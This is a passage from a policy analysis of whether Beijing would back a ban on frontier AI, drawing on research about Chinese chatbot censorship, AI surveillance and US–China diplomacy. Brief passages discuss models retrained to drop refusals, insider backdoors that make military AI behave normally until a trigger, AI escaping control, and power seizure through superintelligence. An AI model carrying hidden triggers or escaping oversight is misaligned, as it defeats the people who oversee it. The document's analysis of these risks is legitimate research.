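Chinese companies' own models worry the Party too, because a chatbot can produce forbidden content without any enemy's involvement. Interim rules issued in 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion or separatism or undermines social stability. Before a company offers the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people, it must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the internet regulator, which recorded 238 such filings in 2024. Slashdot's *China Is Worried AI Threatens Party Rule*, an extract from a Wall Street Journal report, describes further rules that Beijing formalised in November 2025. Companies must filter politically sensitive material out of the training data, and the chatbot must pass an ideological test before its release.

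The best measurements of how models behave under these rules come from Pan and Xu's 2026 study, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, in most cases a hundred times each. The questions covered events censored on social media, subjects of Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages the government had blocked.

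| Model | Year tested | Refusals to questions in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 2023 | 60% |
| DeepSeek | 2025 | about 36% |
| Ernie Bot | 2023 | 32% |
| ChatGLM | 2023 | 10% |
| Five American models | 2023 and 2025 | 0 to 2.8% |

Some answers were false, which is worse than a refusal. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the American models in that part of the study. But BaiChuan and ChatGLM, at about 8 per cent, were within the American models' range, so refusals are a clearer sign of censorship than inaccurate answers are.

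Pan and Xu checked whether something other than government rules could explain the gap in refusals between Chinese and American models. If Chinese training text were the whole cause, the models should refuse much less in English. They did refuse less, but the difference was small compared with the gap between the two countries' models. Most of that gap disappeared on 30 less sensitive questions, which is evidence against a general lack of ability as the cause. ChatGLM, the most forthcoming Chinese model, came out before the 2023 rules took effect, but its academic origins might also explain its openness. Pan and Xu caution that their study cannot prove that regulation caused the refusals.

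These figures give the Party some grounds for confidence. DeepSeek responded to nearly two-thirds of the questions, but a response may simply repeat the official position. The researchers also queried the models through programming interfaces, and consumer apps can add controls, such as deleting a whole conversation. An unapproved answer in a private chat also does less damage than an unapproved post, since only one person sees it unless that person shares it.

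Controlling what chatbots say can make them less useful. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because of a nearby inscription praising Mao Zedong. However, ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots*, an earlier assessment, found that the rules had narrowed what leading models would say without ruining their answers to open-ended questions. If that remains true, the Party can have models that are both capable and compliant, and does not need a ban to protect itself from its own chatbots.

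Beijing's past behaviour also suggests that it would try tighter rules before a ban. Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) describes a cycle since 2017 in which the leadership uses technology to drive growth when it feels technologically weak and reasserts ideological control when it feels strong. Neither phase involves giving up the technology. The leadership may even see the spread of language models as an opportunity. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* found signs of Chinese censorship in every model it tested. Fortune (2026) describes research on how Chinese propaganda enters the open datasets used to train other countries' models, though it does not show that Beijing set out to manipulate American models.

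The controls are weakest once a model leaves its maker's servers. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original refused. Anyone in China who obtains a copy can run it privately. The present rules also barely address what more capable models could do. Regulators can test what a chatbot says about Tiananmen, but an agent that works for days on other people's behalf might organise a petition or publish a company's accounts without writing a forbidden sentence. This possibility is the best reason to think the Party's confidence might not last, but it is a prediction about future systems, and Chinese officials could respond by restricting agents at home while still developing them.

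### What a freeze would hold still

The Party would keep most of its current means of control under a ban. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems under different kinds of government and identifies features that help authoritarian rule, such as mass data integration, overreliance on automation and weak oversight. It finds that these features do not necessarily require accurate or advanced AI.

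A ban would also leave much of the danger in place, which weakens the argument. Existing models could produce the flood of machine-made rumours that Chen describes. A model the size of Llama 3.1 8B, which anyone can download, needs about 2 × 8 billion × 100, or 1.6 × 10^12, operations to write a 100-token post. An H100 chip running at 30 per cent of its top speed could write about 186 such posts a second, or 16 million a day. Even if the true figure were a tenth of that, one chip could produce more text than any team of propagandists, and the draft agreement lets an owner keep up to sixteen such chips without declaring them.

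A freeze would do more to limit the quality of foreign propaganda. Future systems might hold long conversations with millions of people and learn what persuades each of them, and a foreign agency with such a system would worry Beijing far more than one with a large supply of mediocre posts. But a freeze would also deny Chinese censors the stronger models they might use to detect such campaigns. The Party would benefit on balance only if better AI helps persuaders more than censors, and nobody has good evidence on whether it does. Chen's phrase for the future of cybersecurity, "AI versus AI", suggests that the official expects to counter foreign models with Chinese ones.

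A freeze could preserve an American advantage in cyberattacks. Chen named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in the ability to find and exploit software flaws, without alleging that anyone had used them against China. Under the draft, Anthropic and OpenAI could keep running both models, while a Chinese company that had not caught up could no longer train a rival above the Strict Threshold. But China would also benefit if attackers' models stopped improving, because its defenders would have time to find and repair the flaws those models can exploit. Without a ban, each new model may find flaws that the last one missed.

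### Loyalty

Authoritarian rulers watch their own security services closely, because those services have the guns and files to remove them. StratNews Global's *China's intelligence chief outlines hardline five-year security plan* reports that Chen's plan for modernising the ministry combines AI and real-time surveillance with a demand for a "loyal, clean, iron-disciplined" force. The Party has long experience of securing that loyalty from people. It can promote them, imprison them or threaten their families.

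*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because a regime cannot punish an autonomous agent or win its devotion. It adds that automation would leave such regimes with more redundant and disaffected citizens. In Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that a dictatorship has fewer independent bodies that could resist a manipulative AI. An AI that learned to manipulate an American president might still face Congress, the courts, state governors and the press. Both arguments are theoretical, but they apply to China, where Xi Jinping has gathered more personal power than any leader since Mao.

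Even an AI with no aims of its own could be disloyal, because a programmer, a general or a foreign spy could train it to behave normally until it received a particular signal. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists hidden instructions from insiders among the ways someone could take over military AI. The stakes would be much higher with a superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) warns of "snap coups", in which whoever controls the system overturns the existing political or military authority. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies the same reasoning to the United States, but a Chinese leader has at least as much cause to worry about the small group of people who control the system. Some of them might work for a private company. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) mentions that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap to superintelligence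 backed by more than $53 billion. The Party halted Ant Financial's stock market listing in 2020, days after its founder Jack Ma criticised regulators, and it would be unlikely to let a company hold that kind of power.

The same technology could solve the loyalty problem if someone learned to control it. A dictator today needs soldiers, police and officials to carry out orders, and they sometimes refuse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that this check would disappear if AI that obeyed the dictator could perform the main functions of the state. Unlike an officer, software can be tested on a million imaginary orders, and engineers can then copy a version that passes and delete those that fail. A ruler gains nothing if an AI escapes human control, but one who believed that Chinese engineers could prevent this would expect to gain enormously from building advanced AI. The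 regime's security therefore gives the leadership a reason to support a ban only while it doubts that those engineers can keep the AI under control.

### The race and the risk of cheating

Beijing also has to consider what the United States would do. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* uses game theory to examine when a halt serves a state's own interest, and finds that this depends mainly on how much harm losing control of AI would do. But an American superintelligence might be as fatal to a ruling party as one that nobody controls.

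A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the Party puts the cost of losing power at 100, whatever the cause, and the value of winning the race at 20. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the race ends with AI out of anyone's control, and that otherwise each side is equally likely to win. The expected result of racing is then:

0.10 × (−100) + 0.45 × 20 + 0.45 × (−100) = −46

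Under a ban, the Party would lose power only if the Americans cheated and succeeded, so the ban would be the better choice if the chance of that were below 46 per cent. If Beijing thought it had an 80 per cent chance of winning a race that stayed under control, racing would be worth −13.6, and the ban would be better only if the chance of successful cheating were below about 14 per cent. If Beijing were certain of winning, racing would be worth 8, more than any ban.

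The numbers are invented, but they illustrate that fear for the regime gives China the most reason to support a ban when it expects to lose. They also assume the leadership believes that superintelligence is possible and would bring down a rival government. If Beijing expects to lose only exports and prestige by coming second, most of its reason to stop disappears. Scher and colleagues judged in mid-2025 that neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt.

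Distrust makes the bargain even harder. The same paper predicts that Beijing and Washington will each assume the other is hiding chips. It also predicts that leaders will have to weigh the danger of a secret foreign project against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. The Party fears American subversion above almost everything else, so it would probably start by thinking that cheating is likely. Only inspection could lower that estimate, and inspection carries its own risks for the security services.

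### Whether a ban would entrench authoritarian rule

If a ban would suit the Party, its opponents could object that the ban would protect a dictatorship from a disruptive technology, leave its police with everything they now use, and make the Party a joint manager of AI worldwide. Three of the Australian researchers who documented the Party's use of language models warn in Open Forum's *'AI safety' also means protection from authoritarian abuse* that Beijing's definition of AI safety puts the regime's security above human wellbeing. They were not writing about a ban, but an agreement drafted with Beijing could give that definition more standing.

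Other critics object to the monitoring itself. *Escaping the AI Safety Dystopia* (2025), a blog post about an earlier MIRI paper, calls the paper's proposals for chip tracking, centralised data centres and hardware off-switches an "unsettlingly authoritarian roadmap" and warns that they might do more harm than the danger they are meant to prevent. In *Alignment to Evil*, tetraspace argues that governments would set up any shutdown and so would also decide how it ended, and that authoritarians might capture the project that finally built superintelligence.

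Scher and colleagues concede that authoritarians could abuse centralised computing, monitored training and the tracking of researchers, but they argue that the present course is far more dangerous. If a company succeeded in building an obedient superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history, and little could stop them from making their rule permanent. A halt would give societies time to build institutions that could prevent this. They suggest multilateral controls, narrowly defined powers and transparency to limit abuse in the meantime.

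On monitoring, the reply works better for China than for most countries, mainly because the Chinese state already monitors nearly its whole population. MIRI estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide have the skills for the research it wants to restrict, so watching the Chinese ones more closely would add little. A democracy that built a register of such people from nothing would be taking a bigger step. The reply is weaker on safeguards. Foreign inspectors could enforce the multilateral ones, but the precedents MIRI cites for the new powers it proposes are American, and China has no free press or independent courts to expose their misuse.

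The comparison with superintelligence is also persuasive, within limits. Today's surveillance still needs people to act on it. Police visits followed the 2022 lockdown protests, but the government still abandoned most of the lockdown policy within weeks. Under a ban, future protesters and officials who sympathise with them would keep that kind of influence, which they might lose permanently if the government had an obedient superintelligence.

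But MIRI's reply offers Chinese citizens much less than it offers Americans. Time to build better institutions does little good in a country where only the Party may build them, and a halt could last for decades. For a Uyghur family under the Xinjiang platform, the draft would prevent something worse but leave things as they are. The reply is also weaker if superintelligence is a long way off, because the alternative to a ban would then be gradual improvement in ordinary AI, whose effects on political control are much less certain.

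Negotiators could narrow this gap by attaching limits on surveillance to the agreement, but Beijing would then have less reason to sign. They could also make progress against the concentration of power a condition for ending the halt, an idea MIRI mentions. Since council decisions need consensus, Washington could then refuse to lift the restrictions for as long as the Party remained free to build an AI that answered only to its leader, and Beijing would anticipate this.

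MIRI's reply, that obedient superintelligence would make its owners' power permanent, could make the technology more attractive to the rulers MIRI is warning about. The Party's first aim is to stay in power, so if MIRI is right, the Party has more reason than most to want such a system. Only MIRI's other claim, that nobody yet knows how to make such a system obey, gives the Party a reason to stop.

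## Evidence on how far AI strengthens political control

How much the Communist Party would lose or protect by signing a ban depends on how much AI adds to its control. Researchers have measured some of this contribution, mostly for face recognition and other surveillance systems that predate language models. They found effects on protests and arrests, but their estimates have wide margins of error. They have hardly begun to study how much the police gain from language models.

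### Whether unrest makes police buy AI

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Beraja, Kao and colleagues examined whether Chinese police buy face recognition after unrest, and whether it then helps them prevent further unrest. They measured unrest using 9,267 events in China between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database of events that software extracts from news reports worldwide. They also matched almost three million government contracts with a list of 7,837 Chinese face recognition companies, and found 28,023 in which police or other security bodies had bought from a company on the list. They then compared prefectures, the level of government between province and county, quarter by quarter.

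When a prefecture had about 18 more unrest events in a quarter (one standard deviation), its police signed about 0.7 more contracts in the next quarter (0.2 standard deviations), compared with an average of 1.7 per quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest and fell back after the increase, which suggests that the police were reacting to events.

Another factor could still explain both the unrest and the police purchases. A fast-growing city, for example, might have more disputes and also a richer police force. The economists therefore used the weather, because a thunderstorm can keep protesters at home but doesn't directly change what the police want to buy. If purchases also follow the changes in unrest caused by weather, then unrest is probably the cause of the purchases. Weather makes little difference when nobody has anything to protest about, so they let its effect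 vary with whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. An algorithm chose the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measurements and their combinations.

This method gave a larger effect, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. The reason may be that using weather data reduces the influence of errors in the count of events, or that it gives more weight to places that had little AI and so had more reason to buy it. Bad weather can also hurt local incomes and tax revenue, which might affect police budgets, but accounting for both hardly changed the result.

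### Whether the purchases reduced unrest

Beraja and colleagues tested whether weather that usually brings unrest brought less of it where police had already bought more facial recognition. Comparing unrest before and after a purchase would be misleading, because police buy where they expect trouble. The table shows how much the effect of such weather shrank when a prefecture's past purchases were one standard deviation higher.

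| Past purchases | Reduction in the effect of unrest-prone weather | Distinguishable from chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Police face recognition | About a quarter | Yes, narrowly |
| Police face recognition and cameras together | More than half | Yes |
| Police cameras alone | No effective reduction | No |
| AI for other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools | About 5 per cent | No |

The last row matters because well-run local governments might have both more technology and less unrest. If that were the explanation, AI in hospitals and schools should also go with less unrest, and it didn't. The economists also found no sign that ambitious local leaders or earlier unrest explained the pattern.

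The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. With all controls included, the estimated reduction is 28 per cent, but the standard error implies a range of about 2 to 54 per cent.

The economists measured how strongly unrest responded to the weather, so their finding is also narrower than some summaries suggest. CSIS's *The AI-Surveillance Symbiosis in China*, a Washington think tank's guide to this research, says that places with police face recognition were less likely to have unrest afterwards. But in average weather, prefectures that had built up more police face recognition had almost the same amount of unrest as before, and those that had built up both face recognition and cameras had more. Police probably bought the most equipment where trouble was growing, so these results don't mean that it failed, but the study cannot show how much unrest China would have had without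 it.

The count of events also has problems. Only about a quarter of the events were protests, and the rest were demands and threats, such as threats to boycott something. The count would also fall if police became better at keeping protests out of the news. The economists reasonably respond that their counts resemble those from Radio Free Asia, an American-funded broadcaster, and that the results are similar for kinds of event that censors treat differently.

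The study has a larger gap in Xinjiang, because its main analysis leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments, which make up almost 40 per cent of police AI contracts there. It is therefore least informative about the region with the heaviest surveillance. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, a commentary from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), judges that face recognition and tracking have made it much harder for dissidents to organise anonymously, especially in Xinjiang. This is plausible given the data the Xinjiang platform collects, but the commentary does not measure the effect.

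Beraja and colleagues think AI provides part of the Chinese state's power to coerce, but they do not think it is the main source of China's political stability.

### What the suppliers gained

Police purchases also helped the companies that sold the technology. Face recognition companies that won their first police contract after a quarter of high unrest registered about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of nearly half. About five of these were for commercial customers. The economists think this could produce a cycle they call "AI-tocracy", in which AI strengthens the regime and the regime's purchases pay for better AI.

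The evidence for this half of the cycle is weaker than it first appears. Police suppliers registered almost ten more products than companies that won contracts from other public bodies in places with as much unrest. Adjusting for company size and contract value reduces the gap to four, which could be due to chance. The economists argue that the adjustment removes part of the real effect, because a valuable contract is one of the ways police business helps a company. That is reasonable, but it leaves the size of the benefit unclear. The number of registered products is also a poor measure of their quality, and the program that sorted them by customer had a median accuracy of 72 per cent.

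A companion study by three of the same economists examined why police contracts might help suppliers. Police can give a supplier large amounts of video and identity data, which it can use to improve other products. According to CSIS, companies whose first police contract came from a city with above-average surveillance released about three more government products and two more commercial ones than companies without a government contract. The effect lasted at least three years. Companies seem to value the data, since more of them bid for such contracts and they offer lower prices.

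MIRI's draft agreement would leave this cycle mostly intact, because a face recogniser needs far less computing than the agreement's limits allow. The cycle might not extend to the models that the draft does restrict. In IEEE Spectrum's *China’s AI-Tocracy Quells Protests and Boosts AI Innovation*, the co-author Noam Yuchtman says it is an open question how far progress in one kind of AI carries over to others. Street video may help a company that makes self-driving cars, but is less obviously useful to one that trains language models.

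### Surveillance and arrests

Better information can change how a government treats people as well as how often they protest. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), by the political scientist Xu Xu, argues that a ruler who cannot tell opponents from everyone else has to keep the whole population reasonably content, for instance by paying for schools and clinics. Once surveillance identifies the opponents, the ruler can arrest them and spend less on the rest.

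To test this, Xu compared Chinese counties that acquired digital surveillance systems at different times. After a county got its system, the local government spent more on public security, arrested more political activists and provided fewer public goods. The comparison assumes that the counties would have changed in similar ways without the systems. That is doubtful if officials installed the systems first where they expected opposition. Expected opposition could explain the extra spending and arrests, though it less easily explains the fall in public goods.

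Xu's result suggests that the political value of surveillance comes largely from knowing who someone is. Police databases and ordinary face matching already provide that, and a frontier AI ban would not remove them. The result also shows why counting protests can miss the harm. A county might have fewer protests because its few organisers are in prison, while everyone else gets worse services and has nobody left to lead a complaint.

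### People or software

In *The Sentinel State* (2024), the political scientist Minxin Pei argues that outsiders give technology too much credit, and that the Party relies mainly on its organisation and huge amounts of labour for surveillance. Several agencies share the work, local police keep lists of people to watch, and informants, perhaps one per cent of the population, report on colleagues, students and neighbours. Most of this existed before the cameras. He also argues that other dictators cannot copy the system by buying Chinese equipment, because they lack a party with members in every village and workplace.

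The figures on money and staff mostly support Pei. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026), Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, cites a Taiwanese estimate that China spent 1.33 trillion yuan (about $199 billion) on "stability maintenance" in 2019, more than its official military budget. The known contracts for the Sharp Eyes camera programme from 2016 to 2020 add up to about one per cent of that 2019 figure. Sharp Eyes is only one programme, but even if China had spent several times that amount on such programmes, most of the money would have gone elsewhere. Law adds that it is unclear whether AI has reduced the overall cost.

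Some evidence suggests that AI replaces police officers. Beraja and colleagues found that police forces hired fewer people a year after buying face recognition, and that more of the new recruits had desk jobs. But their data include an average of only 59 recruits per prefecture each year, or about 20,000 nationally, and China has some two million police. Even if many recruits are missing from the data, hiring would have to stay lower for years to change the force much.

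Feldstein, in *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Repression*, expects more from the technology, arguing that AI makes surveillance much cheaper and rulers less dependent on agents who may be disloyal. Lopez and Ottinger make a similar point about the labour needed to enforce the law on ethnic unity. Neither argument contradicts Pei's account of the present. If the Party now needs millions of people to watch everyone else, it would gain a great deal from software that could do their work. Pei's evidence therefore shows that Beijing would lose little from a ban at first, but it could lose more in the long run.

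Some political control relies on schools and the media rather than on informants or software. Over decades, they have limited what people know about events such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. An article in China Leadership Monitor, a journal on Chinese politics, argues that few Chinese social media users know enough about such events to look for more information or write about them. Censorship software therefore has less to catch, and improving it would make less difference.

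### How fear spoils the data

Repression also damages the data that AI learns from. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Eddie Yang of Purdue University (not the David Yang who co-wrote *AI-tocracy*) calls this the "authoritarian data problem". A program learns from examples to recognise forbidden posts. When people fear punishment, they stop writing such posts or disguise them, so the training data contains few good examples. In a crisis, people say what they think, and the program has to classify language that was rare in its training data.

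Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, describes a study in which Yang used a model from a Chinese social media company to score the political sensitivity of ten million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network. AI became less accurate at censorship as repression increased, especially during political crises. Training it on more posts from the same censored network barely improved its accuracy, but training it on Chinese-language Twitter posts about similar subjects improved it significantly.

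That last result has limits because, as Law points out, people inside China use codes that seldom appear on Western platforms. Law also cites simulations in which foreign data did not fully make up for the missing examples. Still, foreign data is easy to get, and Yang, in *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, describes information from democracies as valuable to repressive AI. MIRI's draft limits computation and would not stop Chinese censors from collecting this data.

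Yang says in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* that changes to algorithms, computing power or the amount of data are not enough to solve the problem. If Yang is right, better models would not help censors much, and a ban would do little to weaken Beijing's censorship. But the Twitter result gives some reason to doubt this. A large language model has usually been trained on a lot of uncensored Chinese text before any censor adapts it, so it starts with much of what the censors Yang describes lacked. The experiment, from 2023 or earlier, tested software with a single task, and it may understate what censors can do now.

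Even a very good model cannot be trained on a slogan before protesters invent it. In November 2022, protesters in China held up blank sheets of paper, which gave the software no words to detect. A model with access to current news could perhaps have inferred what the paper meant, but the photographs would already have been spreading for some time.

### False alarms

Software that tries to predict who will protest flags far more innocent people than real protesters, because protesters are rare. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) call the choice between too many false alarms and too many missed threats the "autocrat's calibration dilemma", and argue that no amount of computing power can remove it. In their example, a system that is 99 per cent accurate scans a million people and wrongly flags about 10,000 of them.

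This goes too far, because the arithmetic depends on accuracy, which can improve. Suppose a language model read the police file on each of the 10,000 and correctly cleared 99 per cent of them. About 100 innocent people would remain, and officers could visit them all. The second check would do worse than this in practice, because whatever caused the first system's errors, such as a salesman's constant travel, might cause the same errors in the second. A more capable model should still help to sort doubtful cases, but there seems to be no public test of how much.

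Anastasopoulos and Lian are more convincing about how people respond to surveillance. Once citizens learn which words, routes or contacts attract attention, they avoid them, and the system has to learn again. A better model may learn faster, but its data will always come from before people changed their behaviour. They also accept that AI can confirm someone's identity when the police already have a suspect. Most of the systems in *AI-tocracy* did roughly this, so the two works don't really conflict. Face recognition can help police deal with known protesters even if nobody can predict who will protest next.

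Part of the effect may come from fear alone. Anastasopoulos and Lian think governments and sellers exaggerate what AI can do, and that people then censor themselves more than the actual surveillance would require. If so, the deterrent depends little on the software's accuracy, and a freeze on new models would not weaken it. The finding that cameras alone did not reduce unrest is only weak evidence against this, because protesters may have known which cities had face recognition. *Knowing Is Disturbing*, a study of Chinese attitudes to digital control, notes that researchers have largely neglected its psychological effects on individuals.

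### False numbers

AI can also mislead the rulers who use it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued in 2018 that machine learning might turn dictatorships' wish to gather all information in one place from a handicap into an advantage. Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace replied in *Foreign Affairs* in 2022 that officials whose careers depend on a number will distort it, and that a program that learns from the distorted numbers will repeat the distortion with more apparent authority.

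The program can then amplify errors in police records. If two districts have equal amounts of trouble but police recorded slightly more incidents in one of them last year, the software sends more patrols there. Those patrols record more incidents, so the next year's data appear to confirm the software's prediction. In a democracy, journalists, courts or opposition politicians might expose the mistake, but few people in China can safely point it out, and even fewer can if the affected district is Uyghur.

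Farrell has since described the article's claims as plausible arguments that nobody should stake their life on, and he regards Yang's experiment as the first serious test of a similar idea. That seems fair, because Yang showed that fear degrades one kind of data but did not show that AI has led China's leaders to make worse decisions.

In at least one clear case, officials abused such a system. During the pandemic, a phone app gave each person a green, yellow or red health code, and a red code could stop them from travelling. In 2022, when customers of several rural banks in Henan province wanted to protest because they could not get their money, local officials reportedly turned their codes red to keep them away. This worked for a time and needed no sophisticated software. But it also taught people that the codes were not really about health, and anyone in Beijing who relied on the data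 from Henan would have seen an outbreak that did not exist.

Beijing also hopes to use AI to monitor its own officials. Cowhig (2026), in *AI Enlisted in PRC Efforts at Anti-Corruption, Oversight Expansion*, translates a Chinese argument for using it against corruption. Cowhig comments that automated audits may make anti-corruption work more efficient and strengthen the central government, but that the results depend on who controls the data and decides what counts as suspicious. Officials who can change health codes could probably also tamper with the expense records being audited.

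In a November 2026 report for RAND, an American research institute, Rinaldi and Mei attribute these problems to the structure of the security services. Xi Jinping has concentrated political authority over internal security without unifying the many agencies that do the work. They call intelligentization "a workaround, not a restructuring", because AI platforms give central authorities a better view of what local agencies are doing but leave the agencies separate. They also warn that the effort to remove old weaknesses may create new ones.

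A better model could read records in incompatible formats that older software could not combine, and a ban would prevent that improvement. But no model can read a file that a department refuses to share. If refusals and false entries are the main obstacle, Beijing has more to gain from disciplining its officials than from training new models.

### The fall in recorded crime

*AI-empowered safety* partly credits AI for the 12.8 per cent fall in criminal cases in 2025. The fall may be real, but the article offers no comparison that would show AI contributed to it.

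Official crime figures generally count the cases that police open, so they can fall because there is less crime, because fewer victims report it or because officers decline to open a case. Local police have a reason to decline when their superiors want lower numbers. Farrell and his co-authors had this kind of distortion in mind, and it would affect the figures whether or not AI had helped.

Other causes could also have produced a large fall. Chinese police have been arresting telephone fraudsters in large numbers, including many who worked from compounds in Myanmar. The population is ageing, and people who pay by phone carry less cash to steal. Success against a single crime could account for nearly the whole decline. For example, if fraud hypothetically made up 40 per cent of cases and fell by 30 per cent, the total would fall by 12 per cent even if the number of other crimes stayed the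 same.

AI may well have contributed to a fall in fraud. The article describes models that scan for suspicious patterns, such as repeated video calls from unknown accounts, and send warnings to local police before the victim transfers any money. These warnings probably work at least some of the time, but banks also reduce fraud by delaying large transfers, and police by arresting the callers. AI has also created new cases for police, who investigated more than 170 involving online rumours made with AI tools in the first half of 2026.

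The timing does not support the official claim either. Face recognition had been common in Chinese cities for years by 2025, while police forces were only starting to connect language models to their records. If AI caused a sudden improvement that year, it is unclear which kind of AI was responsible. The Ministry of Public Security could settle much of this by comparing places that adopted the same system at different times, as Beraja and colleagues did with unrest. Even then, a fall in fraud or burglary would be weak evidence of stronger political control.

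### What a better model would be worth

A ban would leave the police with the AI they have and deny them the next generation. Nearly all the research instead compares places that had a technology with places that had less of it or none. Beraja and colleagues counted contracts and did not measure each system's accuracy. Their analysis treats a contract from 2015 like one from 2019, although face recognition improved greatly between 2014 and 2020. It therefore cannot show whether better software suppressed more unrest, even for the one kind of AI it covers.

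The effect of the first systems is a poor guide to the value of later ones. Gains may shrink as the software improves. If face recognition goes from identifying 90 faces in 100 correctly to 99, it makes nine fewer mistakes, and further improvement can remove only one more. Gains from language models might instead grow, if greater reliability allowed agents to handle whole cases without an officer. Both possibilities are guesses, and a study of face recognition cannot show whether later systems will bring smaller or larger gains.

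The security services' own research gives only a hint of how far AI strengthens political control. CSET found that their published AI research focused far more on computer vision than on language, although most of it came from the military. According to China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026), private and state institutions across China have proposed systems for predicting protests much like the Fujian Police Academy's, but nobody has shown that the models work. Yuchtman leaves the political effects of other kinds of AI to future research.

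Censorship would be the easiest area to study first. Researchers outside China could publish test posts, or follow real ones, and record how long forbidden material survives before and after a platform adopts a stronger model. If the stronger model removed coded criticism hours earlier, that would be direct evidence of what censors would lose under a freeze. Police work is much harder to study from abroad, because arrest records rarely show whether police got a name from a computer system or from a neighbour.

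## What Beijing's words and actions show about its motives

Chinese leaders' beliefs about how much AI adds to political control would decide Beijing's answer to a ban, and research on how much it actually adds cannot show what they believe. They might fight hard to keep language models that are of little use to the police, or agree to give up useful ones because they were focused on chips. Officials' statements and actions on AI limits are more direct evidence of their motives. Most of the recent evidence comes from three months in late 2026, when Washington and Beijing discussed AI at two summits.

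### What each view predicts

If a ban would leave policing largely untouched, Chinese officials have no reason to mention policing, either in speeches or in private requests. They would argue about factories, chips and status instead. If the state is coming to depend on language models, its diplomats should at some point ask for an exemption, probably on public safety grounds.

A government that mainly feared inspection would welcome talks and statements of principle but resist any arrangement that let foreigners check its computers. If the Party thought a ban would protect its rule, officials would describe loss of control over AI as a danger and support real limits, perhaps before Washington did.

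Some of this evidence would fit more than one view. Officials who keep a motive to themselves sound the same as officials who don't have it. A government might refuse inspectors because it has police secrets, because it plans to cheat, or because it expects the inspectors to spy on its companies. A specific request to exempt police systems would be much easier to interpret.

### China's own proposals

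The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, sets out China's basic position. It states that all countries, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system", have an equal right to develop and use AI. It opposes exclusive groups that hold other countries back, and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt supply chains, a clear reference to American controls on chips. It also calls for tests that grade AI systems by risk, and for AI to remain under human control. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented a longer action plan and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai. Neither document proposes limits on a model's capability or the computation used to train it.

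The 2023 initiative treats political control as something that foreigners might threaten. It opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or to interfere in another country's internal affairs and social order. The Ministry of State Security shares this fear of hostile propaganda. The fear gives Beijing a reason to restrict what foreigners do with AI in China, but it has little bearing on whether Chinese police should get better models.

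The message had hardly changed by September 2026, when a reporter asked whether talks between China and the United States were enough to govern AI worldwide. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, replied that the United Nations should be the main channel and that the system should be "fair and equitable", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Guo added that China was also willing to keep talking to Washington. MIRI's draft would fit poorly with this position because it begins with a council of two. But that council would also give Beijing a veto, which it has in no UN body except the Security Council.

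### The reply to Amodei

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for a global slowdown in AI development, which he wrote would require China's cooperation. He also warned that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world, and asked Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, including by stopping smuggling.

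Beijing answered two days later. The Associated Press's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes Guo as saying "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The commerce ministry called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony ...". *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) remarks that the ministry treated a businessman's blog post like White House policy.

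Chinese commentators focused on a contradiction in the proposal. Xiang Ligang, who writes on technology policy, told the state newspaper Global Times that Amodei accepted the need to cooperate with China while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

This exchange is the closest Beijing has come to answering a call for a slowdown, but it is a poor test of how Beijing would answer a ban. Amodei's essay combined a slowdown with measures designed to keep China behind, so a government could reject it for those measures alone. Amodei also had no authority to offer anything. President Trump played down a slowdown that same weekend and said that "whoever wins AI, wins", so Beijing would have gained little by supporting one. The episode shows that Chinese officials will attack a proposal that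 treats the two countries unequally, and that they had an objection ready that was unrelated to the police.

### The September dialogue

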